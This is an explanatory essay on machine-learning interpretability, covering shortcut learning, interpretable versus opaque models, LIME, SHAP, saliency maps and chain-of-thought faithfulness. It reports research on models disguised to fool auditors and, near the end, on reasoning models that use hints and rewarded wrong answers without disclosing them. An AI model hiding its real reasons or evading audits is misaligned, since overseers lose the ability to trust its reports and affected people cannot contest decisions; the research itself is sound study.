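Neural networks that read X-rays have used similar patterns. Researchers call them shortcuts, meaning features that predict the right answer in the training data for a reason unrelated to the task. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech, Marcus Badgeley and colleagues trained a network on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images.

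The network had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from hospitals in Indiana. Part of the difference arose because the network recognised the hospital. Zech and colleagues calculated that a program that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai image as riskier would have had an AUC of 0.861 on the original test. They found that a network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images. One clue was a small metal marker that technicians place on the patient to show left and right, which looks different from one hospital to another.

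In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found the same weakness in networks for detecting COVID-19. The networks were nearly perfect on held-out images from the same sources as the training data, but far worse on images from elsewhere. Again, they relied partly on markers and lettering at the edges of the images.

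Anyone who tested these networks at a new hospital would have seen the score fall, even without understanding how the networks worked. People who judge models by their performance can fairly say that the original tests were poor and that better tests exposed the fault. Looking at which parts of an image affected the result then helped the researchers find the cause.

Testing a network at a new hospital reveals only the shortcuts that fail there. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Luke Oakden-Rayner, Jared Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes a shortcut that probably works everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube to drain the air. In one large public collection, most images of collapsed lungs show such a tube, so a network can do well by detecting tubes. The network tested in the paper had an AUC of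 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a tube and 0.77 for those without, who still need a diagnosis. Other hospitals use the same tubes, so the network's overall score there could look just as good.

A model with the asthma pattern could also pass a test at any hospital that sends asthma patients to intensive care. To catch the pattern by testing, somebody has to suspect asthma first or run a trial in which the model's advice affects real patients. A reader of the additive model only has to notice that a curve looks strange. This works only if the reader knows some medicine and the model has curves to look at. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* describes a network that answered questions about photographs almost as well as the best humans. When researchers asked it whether a window had drapes, it looked for a bed. They found this by tracking which patches of the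 picture it examined, without needing to read its weights.

### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions when a readable one would do. She gave her reasons in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). One, close to the Ribbonfarm essay's argument, is that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong about the model, because an explanation that was always right could replace it. Another is that people who use an opaque score may not notice when a typing error in a defendant's record has changed the result.

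Rudin also denies that interpretable models are usually less accurate, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or income. After training a model, data scientists usually look at what it does, find missing facts or mistakes in the data, such as the zeros in the heart-rate records, and train it again. An interpretable model makes this easier, so the final result may be more accurate.

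She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs as well. As a weaker alternative, she suggests that anyone who introduces an opaque model should have to report the accuracy of interpretable ones. The weaker rule would replace a general argument about trade-offs with a measurement for each case, and a company whose opaque model was much more accurate could publish that result to defend using it.

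### Predicting who will be arrested again

Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some US courts consult about defendants, with legal consequences as well as statistical ones. Its questionnaire has more than 130 questions, and its owner keeps the formula secret. The news organisation ProPublica collected the scores of more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. From these data, a program that Rudin developed with colleagues found a short list of rules. It predicts another arrest if the defendant is:

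- a man aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23, with two or three earlier offences;
- any age, with more than three earlier offences.

For everybody else it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that these rules are about as accurate as COMPAS.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) found a similar result in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*. COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would be arrested again 65% of the time. A formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions was correct 67% of the time. A more complex learned model, which used seven facts about each defendant, did no better than COMPAS. People recruited online, who read a short description of each defendant, were correct about 62% of the time on average, and 67% of the time when Dressel and Farid pooled their answers. About 45% of the defendants were arrested again, so a program that always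 predicted no arrest would have been correct about 55% of the time.

COMPAS is an imperfect example of an opaque system, because its formula is secret but might be quite simple, and a court could order it disclosed. Dressel and Farid's complex model is better evidence against opaque learning, because it was no more accurate than a model that used only two facts about each defendant.

The rules are also easy to object to. They predict that a 19-year-old man with no criminal record will be arrested, purely because of his age and sex. A defendant's lawyer could raise this objection after reading one line of the rules, whereas with COMPAS she would have to guess what the score depended on. Another objection is that the data record arrests rather than crimes, so a person who lives where the police make more arrests is more likely to be counted as reoffending.

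### Why many models may be equally accurate

Rudin expects results like this to be common because of the Rashomon effect. If many models come close to the best possible accuracy, she argues, at least one of them is probably simple enough to read. Breiman had used the same effect as a reason to distrust readable formulas, but Rudin thinks it lets people choose a model that experts find sensible.

Chance events help explain why so many models are equally accurate. Suppose 100 defendants have identical records, and 35 of them will be arrested again for reasons that appear nowhere in the data, such as losing a job next spring. The best prediction is that none will be arrested again, which is right for 65 of them. A network with a billion weights cannot do better, because nothing in the records distinguishes the 35 from the others. Once a short rule has reached that limit, extra complexity only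 gives a model more ways to memorise chance patterns in the training data.

This makes Rudin's conclusion likely in some fields but doesn't prove it, because a thousand near-best models may all be large networks. Her reasoning is also much weaker when the outcome involves little chance. People agree about nearly every handwritten digit, so the highest possible accuracy is close to 100%, and a simple model that gets 82% right falls well short of it.

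Choosing among readable models is also difficult. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can show visibly different patterns. One might show pneumonia risk jumping at age 67, while another shows it rising gradually. Each pattern accurately describes its own model, but neither deserves much trust as an account of pneumonia without other evidence.

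Lending seems to be one of the noisy fields. *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), by Rudin and the historian Joanna Radin, discusses a competition based on real credit data. The organisers expected contestants to train an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin's team found that the methods it tried differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, and submitted an interpretable model instead. This agrees with what Hoadley said about credit scoring. But *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) reports that ensembles of trees have become popular with lenders because they predict better than logistic regression.

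### Tables of data in 2025 and 2026

Larger comparisons supported Rudin until recently. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 tables of data. After 68,500 training runs, the paper concluded that there was "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability.

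These comparisons did not include today's strongest opaque models, which are called tabular foundation models. Each is a large neural network trained in advance, often on millions of artificial tables. Given a new table, it uses the past cases and their outcomes to predict the outcomes of new cases, without further training.

These models have widened the gap. In June 2025, *TabArena* (2025), a public ranking of methods on 51 tables, gave the best version of a modern additive model 1,292 points and the leading method 1,569. The points work like chess ratings, so the leader should beat the additive model on about five tables in six. By October 2026, the additive model had 1,254 points and the leader had 1,957, according to *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), so the leader should win on about 98% of tables.

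The points show how often a method wins, and a method can win every time by a hair. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, measured the size of the difference on four collections that contain 386 tables in total. These are the average percentages of correct predictions:

| Method | CC-18 | TabArena-Lite | TALENT | BeyondArena |
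|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 76.4 | 80.6 | 73.8 | 78.0 |
| Additive model | 84.0 | 86.5 | 77.9 | 82.5 |
| Boosted trees (CatBoost) | 84.9 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| Foundation model (TabICLv2) | 87.2 | 88.0 | 83.0 | 83.9 |

The additive model is close to the boosted trees on three of the collections and two points behind on the fourth. It trails the foundation model by 1.4 to 5.1 points. Logistic regression, which is what many people mean by a readable model, is 6 to 11 points behind. The gap between the additive model and the foundation model is larger for predicting quantities, such as a price, than for choosing between categories. On 119 tables where the task was to predict a quantity, the additive model's typical error was about a quarter larger.

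Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 past cases from each table. A bank has far more, so the accuracy gap between understandable and opaque models may be wider there. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models are most competitive on small tables and lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many facts.

Averages hide a lot of variation between tasks. *XNNTab* (2025) tests a neural network whose internal features people can translate into rules. On seven tables of data, its results ranged from very slightly ahead of the best opaque model to 0.064 behind, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables and finds no stable ranking among them for sorting cases into categories, so a lender could not simply adopt one readable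 model for every task. The methods that search most thoroughly for a short formula also take much longer to train, so an understandable model can require more of an engineer's time.

Several groups are trying to build readable models that are as accurate as foundation models. Eisenberg and colleagues' method uses a foundation model to find past cases similar to the new one, then fits a simple weighted sum to those cases. It comes within about 1.1 points of the foundation model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a version of a foundation model that predicts by a weighted vote of past cases. It was right 82.9% of the time across 55 tables, compared with 83.3% for the opaque original.

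These methods move some of the opacity instead of removing it. A refused applicant could learn that each missed payment took 10 points off her score, or that the lender compared her with certain borrowers who defaulted. But the reasons why a missed payment took only 3 points off her neighbour's score, or why those borrowers counted as similar to her, would still be inside the foundation model. Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their weights do not explain how the similar cases were chosen.

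For a lender with 100,000 applicants, a gap of 1.4 to 5.1 points would mean 1,400 to 5,100 more wrong decisions. These errors would do real harm, and most of the people harmed would never know. Accuracy cannot settle whether having reasons for decisions is worth the extra errors. The IBM researcher Dmitry Malioutov told Nautilus that he offered an insurance company an accurate neural network and a less accurate set of rules. The company chose the rules, even though every percentage point mattered to it.

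### Images, speech and language

Rudin's evidence comes mostly from tables, and the most common reply is that images, speech and language are different. Unlike a column in a lender's table, a single pixel in a photograph has no meaning of its own, and nearly every pixel changes if a cat moves slightly to the left. No sum of separate curves can recognise the cat, because recognising it depends on how thousands of pixels fit together. Goworek and colleagues' results for handwritten digits, where the simple comparison with average pictures made six times as many errors as the trained network, give an idea of how much accuracy can be lost.

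Rudin and her colleagues have tried to close this gap by changing what people have to read to understand a model. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues built a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of its training photographs. It can show the matches behind its answer, such as the bird's head beside a similar sparrow's head. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same design. But Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) that the network can rate two parts as similar when people see no likeness, so a person can follow the final comparison without being able to understand how the network measures similarity.

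Mirai is an opaque network that predicts breast cancer from mammograms. In *AsymMirai* (2024), Jon Donnelly, Luke Moffett and colleagues replaced its later stages with a simple comparison of the left and right breasts. A radiologist can see where the two sides differ most and judge whether that difference is worrying. The readable version had an AUC of 0.79 for cancer within one year, against 0.84 for Mirai, and 0.66 for cancer within five years, against 0.71. The loss is modest, but the simpler model would give a lower rating to some women whom Mirai would have flagged.

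For speech and language, the accuracy gap is too wide for interpretable models to be a practical alternative. No existing interpretable model can transcribe a conversation or translate a contract nearly as well as large neural networks can, let alone write software.

Rudin and Radin describe a conference audience that had to choose between a human surgeon and a more reliable but opaque robot, much as in Hinton's example. Nearly everybody chose the robot, but Rudin and Radin object that nobody had asked why it needed to be opaque. That objection is a good one for a program that estimates the risk of surgery from a patient's record, because a readable model may score within a few points of the best one. The designers of a robot that guides a blade by camera would have a much better reason for opacity, because the robot has to recognise tissue.

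## Explanations added to opaque models after training

A hospital or lender whose most accurate model is opaque can keep it and use a second program to analyze its behavior and explain each result. Lipton called such explanations post hoc. They come from outside the model, unlike the records a propagator program keeps as it runs or the reasons a language model writes for its own answers. If they were good enough, people could use an accurate but opaque system and still question it as Sussman wants.

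### Faithful and convincing explanations

A faithful explanation reports what produced the result, but an explanation can be convincing without being faithful. Gilpin says in her lecture slides, *Explaining Explanations in AI*, that an explanation must describe the system's operation accurately and be understandable to people.

Readers can tell whether an explanation convinces them, but checking whether it is faithful requires comparing it with the model. A short explanation of a large network will not match it everywhere, so Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set a more modest standard called local fidelity, which requires the explanation to match the model's behaviour only for cases close to the one in question. An explanation that is accurate for one applicant may therefore be useless for another.

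### LIME: a simple model around one case

Ribeiro and colleagues built a program called LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It never looks inside the model. To explain a refused loan, it would:

1. invent several thousand applicants by varying the facts in the real applicant's record;
2. run the model on each of them and note the score;
3. give each invented applicant a weight, which is larger the closer they are to the real one;
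4. fit a simple weighted sum, limited to a few facts, to those scores;
5. report the weights in that sum as the explanation.

If the lender's model were the two-weight formula, LIME would find about the same weights, 0.5 for income and −10 for missed payments, whichever applicant it started from. For a neural network, the weights depend on the applicant. A missed payment might lower the score by 10 points near one applicant's record and have no effect near another's. For text and photographs, LIME deletes words or greys out patches instead of changing numbers.

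In one test, Ribeiro and colleagues trained models that used no more than ten words to decide whether a review was favourable, so they knew which words mattered. LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. This is good evidence of faithfulness, but only for models that people could already read. Ribeiro's team also describes cases where LIME must fail. If a network labels every brownish photograph "retro", no patch of the picture is responsible. If a model's score is strongly nonlinear even among cases close to the applicant's, no simple weighted sum will fit it. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that LIME's weights are also uncertain because it works from a random sample of invented cases. Two runs on the same refusal could therefore give an applicant different reasons.

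### SHAP: dividing the score among the facts

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method based on game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide a payment among players who earned it together. SHAP treats the facts about the applicant as the players, and the gap between her score and the average score as the payment.

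The program starts with what the model would predict if it knew nothing about her. It then fills in her facts one at a time and notes how far each one moves the prediction. The effect of a fact can depend on which facts are already there, so the program averages its effect over every possible order. In symbols, the contribution of fact i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

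Here n is the number of facts, and the sum runs over every set S of facts that does not include i. |S| is the number of facts in the set, and f(S) is the average prediction when the model is given only those facts. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the average prediction when i is added to S.

Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 50,000 and 0.5 missed payments. The average score is then 25 − 5 = 20. The refused applicant, with an income of 40,000 and two missed payments, scored 0, so SHAP has a gap of −20 to divide. The loan formula simply adds its terms, which means that the order makes no difference and each contribution is the weight times the distance from the average:

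income: 0.5 × (40 − 50) = −5

missed payments: −10 × (2 − 0.5) = −15

Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that give each fact a number and add up the numbers, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output. A missing fact must get a zero. If a change to the model makes a fact count for at least as much as before, whatever the other facts are, its number must not fall. LIME's usual settings can violate the first or third condition.

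The proof does not specify whom the lender should compare her with. If the comparison group had an average income of 30,000, her income would contribute +5, and the lender would tell her that it had counted in her favour. Both figures are correct, and the lender chooses which one to send.

Exact calculation also becomes slow as the number of facts grows. Twenty facts form more than a million sets, so the software usually works from a sample of them. To leave a fact out, it commonly substitutes values from other people's records, which can produce impossible people, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job.

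### When equal blame gives the wrong advice

Suppose a lender refuses only applicants who have both a low income and a missed payment, and SHAP compares a refused applicant with someone who has neither problem. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, adding the low income first leaves the result at 0, and adding the missed payment then changes it to 1. In the other order, the low income changes the result. SHAP averages the two orders and attributes half of the refusal to each fact, even though correcting either one would have got the applicant the loan.

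A stricter lender refuses anyone who has either problem. Whichever problem SHAP fills in first accounts for the whole refusal, and the second adds nothing. SHAP averages over both orders, so it again attributes half the refusal to each problem. This applicant must correct both problems to be approved, while the first woman had to correct only one, but SHAP gives them the same explanation.

SHAP's explanations are correct for both lenders. They divide the difference between two results among the inputs, but the applicants wanted to know what would have changed the decision. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have led to a different result. The first lender could write, "We would have approved you if you had missed no payments, or if your income had been higher." A program can find such changes by trying altered records until the result is different, usually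 looking for the smallest alteration.

Counterfactuals have an advantage over LIME's approximate weights in a dispute, because anyone allowed to run the model can enter the altered record and see whether the decision changes. But many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and the lender can choose which to give. If its network would have approved an applicant with an income of 70,000 or with a different postcode, a letter that mentions only income is accurate but omits the postcode, which she would most want to challenge. Requiring the smallest change doesn't settle the choice, since somebody has to decide whether an extra 30,000 of income is a smaller change than moving house. Even if she does raise her income, the lender may have replaced the model by the time she applies again.

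### Pictures that ignored the network

Explanations of image networks are often saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered. The simplest kind shows how much a slight change to each pixel would change the network's score. The maps can look persuasive, for example when one highlights a bird and leaves the background dark.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and redrew the maps at each stage. By the end, the network could no longer recognise anything, so a faithful map should have changed a great deal. Maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM did, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. With two other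 methods, the outline of the bird in the image stayed visible, but which pixels counted for the answer and which against it became random.

They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised over 95% of these labels but could only guess on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in any picture without any training. A person who sees the outline of a bird may easily conclude that the network relied on the bird.

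*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the verdict on Guided Backpropagation, arguing that results of the random-weights test depend on the task. When tested on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. This seems a fair correction, since almost any map will highlight the object in a picture that has only one. But the result helps the method less than it may appear to, because a radiologist looking at a map of one chest X-ray doesn't know whether the method works on that picture and, as the same paper says, nobody knows what the correct map would be.

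### Models built to look innocent

The misleading explanations described so far were accidental. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues asked how a dishonest owner could mislead people deliberately. They imagined a company that wants to use a biased model and must let regulators run it, but need not show them its code.

LIME and SHAP learn about a model mostly from altered records, which tend to look different from real ones. Slack and colleagues exploited this difference by training a detector to tell the two apart. They then used a biased model to decide on records that looked real and a harmless model for those that looked altered. Volkswagen had cheated in much the same way, with software in its diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution until the test was over.

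Each biased model relied only on race or sex. One predicted reoffending from a defendant's race, using the COMPAS data, another predicted violent crime from a community's racial make-up, and a third judged German loan applicants by sex. The harmless models relied on a decoy, which was an irrelevant fact or, for the loans, the size of the payments relative to income. LIME ranked the decoy as the most important fact for every held-out defendant and community, and for 91% of the loan applicants. The disguised models made exactly the same decisions about real people as the undisguised ones.

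SHAP was harder to fool. With one decoy, the trick shifted SHAP's explanations away from race or sex in 84% of the COMPAS cases, all of the communities and 85% of the loans. With two decoys, it succeeded in only about 70% of the cases in the two crime datasets. The models built to fool SHAP also agreed with the biased originals on only 75% to 91% of real cases, which is a drawback for their owner. Work on explanation methods that resist the trick continues, for example in *SHLIME* (2025).

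A regulator might have caught these models with a simpler check, changing only the race in a real defendant's record. The new record will often look real too, and the decision will flip. Reading the software might also expose the fraud, because a program that sorts real people from invented ones has no legitimate purpose there. This supports Sussman's view that people need access to the code as well as the explanation, although an owner could train a single network to do the sorting, leaving no such program to find.

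### Methods that disagree about the same decision

Even a company that uses these methods honestly can get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used the methods at work. Twenty-one had often seen two methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One of them had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal that differed on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against refusing.

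Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, they compared the eleven words each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one word in ten had the same rank in both lists. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical. The rankings from two methods that rank single pixels were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.001.

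Two methods can both describe the loan formula correctly and still disagree, because they measure different things. For the refused applicant, a method that measures slopes gives income a positive number, +0.5, because earning more would raise her score. SHAP gives it a negative number, −5, because she earns less than average. But the conflicts were at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods make more, and different, mistakes as models become more complex. Somebody looking at two conflicting bar charts cannot tell whether the methods are measuring different things or making mistakes.

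They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with such methods and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model itself so that different methods give similar explanations of it. This would reduce some of the confusion for data scientists, but explanations that agree can still be wrong.

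### Do explanations help people decide?

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help a person who has to act on a model's advice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied this in four experiments with 3,800 people, publishing their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Its weights were visible to some participants and hidden from others. The model's predictions were practically the same for everyone.

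People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what the model would predict. They followed its advice no more closely than people who had the hidden eight-fact model, although they would have done better, on average, to accept the model's price every time. For an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the formula set the price far too high because it added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom. Surprisingly, people who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

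Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the visible formula gave people too much to look at, so they overlooked the odd number of bathrooms. When they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, the difference almost disappeared. People with visible formulas also did better when they had to make their own estimate before they saw the model. A hospital could easily copy that by asking doctors to record an opinion first.

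These participants saw the model's real weights rather than an approximation by LIME or SHAP, so the experiments are evidence about understandable models. They are a warning for Rudin's side too, because a doctor who can see the whole pneumonia model may still miss its mistake about a particular patient.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested attached explanations more directly in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, with 1,626 people. They suspected that explanations had looked useful in earlier studies because the AI was much better than the people, so anything that made people agree with it raised their scores. So they chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good, which were judging whether beer and book reviews were favourable and answering logic questions from a law school entrance test.

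On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and how confident it was reached 89%, better than either alone. Others also saw the words that LIME ranked as most important, and they reached 88%, not a real difference. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, they improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong.

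Better explanations did not solve this. In one version, a researcher chose the highlighted phrases by hand and showed the case for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure. Accuracy did not improve significantly, but 70% of people judging beer reviews said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Users' opinions of an explanation are evidently a poor measure of whether it helps them.

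### Larger reviews and the role of feedback

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, people helped by an AI did 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much results vary) better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better on its own, the people or the AI. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

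The combined result did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the same researchers asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People probably need to be good at a task to tell when to overrule the AI, and without that skill they overrule it when it is right.

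In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind that review and found that most gave people no chance to learn. Only ten included conditions in which participants were told the right answer after each case. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations, but when participants had both explanations and feedback, the pair did better by 0.30.

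The second figure comes from only 24 comparisons, and its likely range runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. No study varied feedback while keeping everything else the same. The pattern is still plausible, because someone who learns after each case whether the AI was right can notice that it tends to be wrong when it highlights certain words. Without feedback, people can only judge whether the explanation sounds reasonable.

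Lenders and courts get little feedback of this kind about the people they refuse or jail. Weather forecasters get much more, as do radiologists who see biopsy results. If Berger and colleagues are right, explanations attached to opaque models are most likely to mislead their users in lending and the courts.

### Finding faults and contesting decisions

The same methods are more useful to engineers. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then called any animal in snow a wolf. They showed ten of its answers, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After seeing the patches LIME highlighted, only 3 students trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

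Another test used a fault that nobody had planted. A classifier sorted messages from internet discussion groups into Christian and atheist with 94% held-out accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and happened to appear almost entirely in the atheist group. On web pages about the same subjects, the classifier was right only 57% of the time. A version trained without many of these accidental clues scored 89% on the held-out messages but 69% on the web pages, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the worse classifier. People with no training in machine learning usually picked the better one after reading explanations of a few messages. Others improved the bad classifier by marking words for it to ignore, each spending less than four minutes per round.

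Testing on new web pages would have revealed the fault too, just as testing at a new hospital revealed the shortcuts in X-ray networks, but the explanations also showed what to fix. An engineer can use an unreliable method because she treats its output as a lead to check, and a false lead wastes only an afternoon. If LIME highlights snow, for example, she can collect photographs of huskies in snow and test the classifier on them.

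A refused applicant can't do any of this. She has no copy of the model, only one explanation of one decision, written by the company she is arguing with. The company chose the method, the comparison group and which of several true counterfactuals to mention. If six methods rank her postcode anywhere from first to tenth in importance, the company can send her the one that ranks it tenth without lying. An explanation that is merely convincing can be worse for her than none, since she may correct the wrong thing.

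An applicant who was refused a loan would be better off if her own expert could run the lender's model on altered copies of her record. The expert could change only the postcode, then only the missed payments, then only the income, and then combinations of the three. A few runs would show which changes would have reversed the refusal. The same test would show whether a false radar signal made a car brake, and it works on an opaque model. However, the lender would have to keep the version of the model it used to refuse her, and the law may entitle her only to a notice of the lender's main reasons.

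This would give her part of what Sussman asks for. She would have facts about the decision that the lender could not easily dispute, and she could argue that a postcode should not matter. But she still would not know why the network treats her postcode as it does, and the lender might not know either. The test is more difficult with a photograph or a scan. An expert can change the missed-payments field in a loan record, but to find out whether a network relied on a shadow in someone's lung, the expert has to edit the shadow out of the image, and the network may react to the edit itself.

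## Language models that state their own reasons

A lender could also have a language model assess its applications and explain each refusal. LIME and SHAP produce weights and charts from outside a model, but a language model can write a paragraph in plain English and then answer questions about it. This looks like what Sussman asked for in 2015. The model can always produce an explanation, but it is difficult to find out whether that explanation is true.

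### How chain of thought works

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The software adds that token to the text, runs the network again, and repeats. A chain of thought is the working a model writes out before it answers. If a model is applying the loan formula and writes "0.5 × 40 = 20", that 20 becomes part of the text it reads when it predicts the next step. Writing out the working allows more steps of calculation than fit into a single prediction, so models usually do better at mathematics and programming when they write at length first. Developers call a model trained to do this a reasoning model.

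The written reasoning can therefore affect the answer. But the network's input still includes the whole application when it predicts "refused", so the refusal can result from something the reasoning leaves out. For example, a postcode in the application may produce the refusal while the reasoning discusses missed payments.

Ordinary training does little to prevent this. A model first learns to predict text people wrote, including millions of explanations, so it learns what explanations usually look like. In later training, a program gives the model problems, scores its final answers, and adjusts the weights to make the written steps that came before good answers more likely. A false statement in those steps gets the same reward as a true one if it doesn't make the answer worse. If people also rate the explanations, they reward the ones they find convincing, because they can't see the model's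 calculation either.

Suppose a lender trains a model on 10,000 old loan decisions and the letters explaining them. The clerks avoided lending to people from certain postcodes, but their letters mentioned only income and missed payments. The model could learn to refuse people from those postcodes and write letters about missed payments. Anyone who judged its letters by how well they matched the old ones would rate them highly, even though they left out a real reason for the refusals.

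Researchers can test whether a model uses its written working by changing that working. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers cut a chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a wrong figure in the working changes the answer, the model was using that figure. The results depend on the model, the task and the structure of the working, so no model has a single fixed degree of faithfulness. These experiments can also miss a factor the working leaves out, such as the postcode, because a model may use that factor as well as every line of its working.

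### Hints that models used but did not mention

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint pointing to one of the answers. Some hints had a professor favouring that answer, some placed it in the question's hidden data, and some presented it as obtained through unauthorised access to a system. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was probably the cause, and a faithful chain of thought would have mentioned it.

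Some switches happen by chance, so the score needs a correction. Suppose that, on 1,000 questions with four options each, a model switches to the hinted answer 200 times and to the other two options 40 times in total. Chance seems to account for about 20 switches per option, so the hint caused about 180 of the 200. If the working mentions the hint in 45 cases, the score is 45 ÷ 180, or 25%.

That was the average score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 39%. On the hint about unauthorised access, which an overseer would most want to know about, Claude scored 41% and R1 19%. Claude's unfaithful workings were longer on average than its faithful ones, so the models were not leaving the hint out to save space.

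Chen and colleagues also trained models in artificial settings that rewarded a wrong answer if a hint pointed to it. The models learned to take the hinted answer more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. One question asked which of four things increases the risk of cancer. In its working, the model first favoured obesity, the right answer, then switched to fish, the hinted answer, and justified it at length. The training had rewarded the choice of fish but had no way to reward an honest explanation of that choice.

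More training on hard problems, with rewards for correct answers, raised the scores at first, but they levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

Zaman and Srivastava (2026) dispute what the test measures. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, they argue that a model's working can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because an incomplete account may still truthfully report the steps it includes. This is a fair distinction, but such an account would be little comfort to an applicant if it left out that their postcode had affected the decision.

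METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, raised a different objection in a 2025 blog post. Chen's hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. When METR made the hints complicated enough to require intermediate steps, the models almost always wrote those steps down. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence about a long calculation than about a simple influence. A plan to attack a computer network takes many steps, so much of it will probably appear in the written reasoning, whereas a model can mark an applicant down for her postcode without writing out any steps.

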